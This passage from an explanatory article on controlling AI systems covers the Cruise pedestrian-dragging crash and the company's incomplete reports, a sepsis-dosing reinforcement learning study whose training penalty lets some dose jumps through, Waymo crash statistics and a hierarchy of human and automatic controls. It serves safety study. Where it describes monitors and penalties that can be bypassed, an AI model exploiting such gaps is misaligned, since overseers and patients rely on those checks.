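NHTSA found that the car dragged her about 20 feet. California's DMV put the car's speed at 7 mph and concluded that the manoeuvre had probably worsened her injuries, as Anchorage Daily News (2023) reported. Prosecutors later said the car had not detected her underneath, according to Local News Matters (2024).

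The car had reached a safe state when it stopped, but it then pulled over, which is usually safer after a minor collision because it protects the car's passengers and other drivers. After this collision, staying still was the only safe response, and the software could determine that only by classifying the collision correctly. Cruise's recall filing doesn't specify whether the faulty part was a trained model, and a conventional program with the same wrong classification would also have dragged the pedestrian. The crash is therefore evidence about fallbacks, not about AI errors in particular.

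Cruise changed the software so that the car would have stayed put in this situation. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash that risked serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023). At that rate, a fleet could drive several million test miles without encountering the problem, and then cause between 3 and 27 such crashes in 271 million miles of service.

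Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, which the agency discovered from video it had requested. Anyone who read only that the car had braked hard and stopped would have concluded that its fallback had worked. Cruise paid a $1.5 million civil penalty for the incomplete reports. It later admitted providing a false record and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

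### Sepsis dosing

Patients with severe sepsis may need vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure. An AI that sets the dose can't simply be switched off, because blood pressure can collapse if the drug stops suddenly. A sudden large increase in the dose can also raise blood pressure too far or disturb the heart's rhythm.

Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained an AI on US hospital records to recommend one of five levels of vasopressor and a level of fluids. They compared its recommendations with what clinicians had done for 2,160 other patients. They also looked for consecutive recommendations that jumped between no vasopressor and the highest level.

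| | Clinicians | Original AI | Modified AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one such jump | 2.6% | 35% | 7.9% |
| Share of the time on vasopressors | 15% | 38% | 24% |
| Estimated value of the treatment | 7.16 | 10.9 | 8.07 |

The original AI considered only the patient's current condition, so it didn't take into account how much a new dose differed from the last one. Jia and colleagues added that difference to its inputs, and added a penalty during training proportional to

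max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0),

with doses in micrograms per kilogram per minute. The typical highest dose is 0.786, so a jump to it from zero incurs a penalty. But a jump from the lowest non-zero level, typically 0.04, is only 0.746. It escapes the penalty, and the 7.9% doesn't include it. Jia and colleagues do report that the modified AI's dose changes were much smoother overall.

A monitor that reacts only after the AI has affected the patient would be a poor safeguard here. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, acts within minutes, so the patient may already have come to harm by the time a monitor detects a collapse in blood pressure. It takes even longer to learn whether the treatment was right. Jia and colleagues judged this by whether patients were alive after 90 days.

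But a few lines of conventional software outside the AI component could still prevent sudden jumps by comparing each recommended dose with the last one and blocking any change above a limit before the patient receives it. That would reduce the 7.9% to zero, which a training penalty can't guarantee. Doctors would need to be able to authorise exceptions, because clinicians made the same jump for 57 patients, perhaps in emergencies.

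The outside check can't detect when a steady, moderate dose is wrong for a particular patient, because doctors don't agree on the best strategy and so nobody can write it down as a rule. For this kind of error, the product depends on the AI itself and on the clinicians who use it. A later paper, *Safety-driven design of machine learning for sepsis treatment* (Burden, Jia and colleagues, 2021), begins by modelling the clinical workflow around the AI.

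The safety measure appears to have removed about three-quarters of the AI's estimated advantage over clinicians. The original AI scored 3.74 points more than the clinicians, and the modified AI scored 0.91 more. However, these scores come from a statistical model of the hospital records, and neither AI was used to treat patients. The estimates are least reliable where the AI's choices differ most from what doctors did, so some of the lost advantage may not have been real.

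### How a smaller AI share can mean more harm

When the AI is safer than whatever replaces it, limiting it can cost lives. Suppose people crash at a rate of 1.0 per million miles and an AI at 0.2. If the AI drives every mile, the total is 0.2, and the AI is involved in every crash. Now suppose a regulator gives a quarter of the miles back to people. The total becomes

0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40.

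The number of crashes has doubled, but the AI's share has fallen from 100% to 37.5%, and the number of crashes involving the AI has fallen by a quarter. A regulator who tracked only the last two figures would consider the policy a success.

A more selective limit can have the opposite effect. Suppose half of the AI's crashes happen on 5% of the miles, perhaps near construction zones. The AI's crash rate there is 2.0, twice that of people. If people drive those miles and the AI drives the rest, the total falls from 0.2 to 0.15.

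| Who drives | AI crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI everywhere | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 100% |
| People drive a typical quarter of the miles | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 37.5% |
| People drive the 5% that are hardest for the AI | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 67% |

At these rates, handing any quarter of the miles back to human drivers would reduce crashes only if people drove those miles more safely than usual. Even if all of the AI's crashes happened in that quarter, its rate there would be 0.8, still below the human rate of 1.0. In general, a limit that hands work back to people reduces harm only where the AI does worse than they do, so regulators need crash rates for specific conditions as well as an overall average.

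### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's robotaxis provide the largest real-world comparison between an AI driver and human drivers. Through June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
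|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

The difference varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. In many of those, the other driver may have hit the Waymo. *Rise of the machines*, an independent study of earlier crashes, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

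The injury crash rate for human drivers is partly an estimate. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raised the rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

Robotaxis also often drive empty, which leaves fewer people to injure, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out. This can't explain most of the difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%.

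The comparison has more important limitations. It covers only surface streets, so it can't show whether keeping Waymo off freeways prevents injuries or causes them by sending passengers to human drivers. It adjusts for where the cars drive but not for the time of day. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, Waymo would have to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower.

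The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, did the independent study. Its researchers read the crash reports for 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer of these crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for people, according to Smart Cities Dive. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The study is based on only 64 driverless crashes. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

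All this is strong evidence that replacing Waymo's cars with average human drivers on the same streets would cause more injuries. It isn't evidence against limits in general, because these cars already operate within a restricted domain and staff can advise them remotely. Their safety record reflects both the AI and these safeguards.

Human-driven cars with good conventional safeguards are a tougher comparison. Waymo reports a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that compared its cars with newer human-driven ones, which typically have better safety features. Waymo's cars still had 90% fewer injury claims. Automatic braking and similar aids therefore don't seem to close the gap, though Waymo did the study with the insurer Swiss Re and it covered fewer miles.

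### Choosing between kinds of control

McDermid offers a practical way to choose a protection, starting with the most direct form of human control:

1. If a person has the time, knowledge and skill to overrule the AI, rely on that person.
2. If not, but the product is safe when switched off, fit an automatic off switch.
3. If it isn't safe when off, show that it can keep operating until it reaches a minimum risk state.

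In the last two cases, people control the product mainly by deciding whether to deploy it. Each step down the list requires more evidence about the technology. The knowledge in the first step should also come from outside the AI. A doctor who can judge a vasopressor dose only from the AI's own summary of the patient may end up clicking "OK" on everything.

By this method, the warehouse robot needs an automatic stop because a supervisor can't react within a second. The motorway car needs a minimum risk state. A doctor using the sepsis AI has time to check a dose before giving it, but may not know whether it is the best one.

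The York researchers also borrow the hierarchy of controls from conventional safety engineering. McDermid and colleagues recommend several layers of control rather than relying on any single one. A companion paper on AI guardrails, by McDermid, Clegg, Jia and Habli, proposes a way to define such a hierarchy for general-purpose AI.

Human control may not always be more effective than controls inside the model. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected, while Jia and colleagues' changes to their model left 170 patients with the largest dose jumps, down from 756. But retraining a model can remove the controls inside it. A doctor might also spot a jump from zero to the highest dose much more easily than a wrong grade on an X-ray.

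Changing the model lowers *a*, the number of dangerous errors, and a person who catches errors lowers *q*, the chance that each one gets through. If doctors caught half of the remaining jumps, the number of affected patients would fall from 170 to about 85, fewer than with either control alone. This estimate assumes that doctors catch the modified AI's errors as easily as the original's, but they may not, because training may have removed the most obvious errors and left the ones that look like sensible doses.
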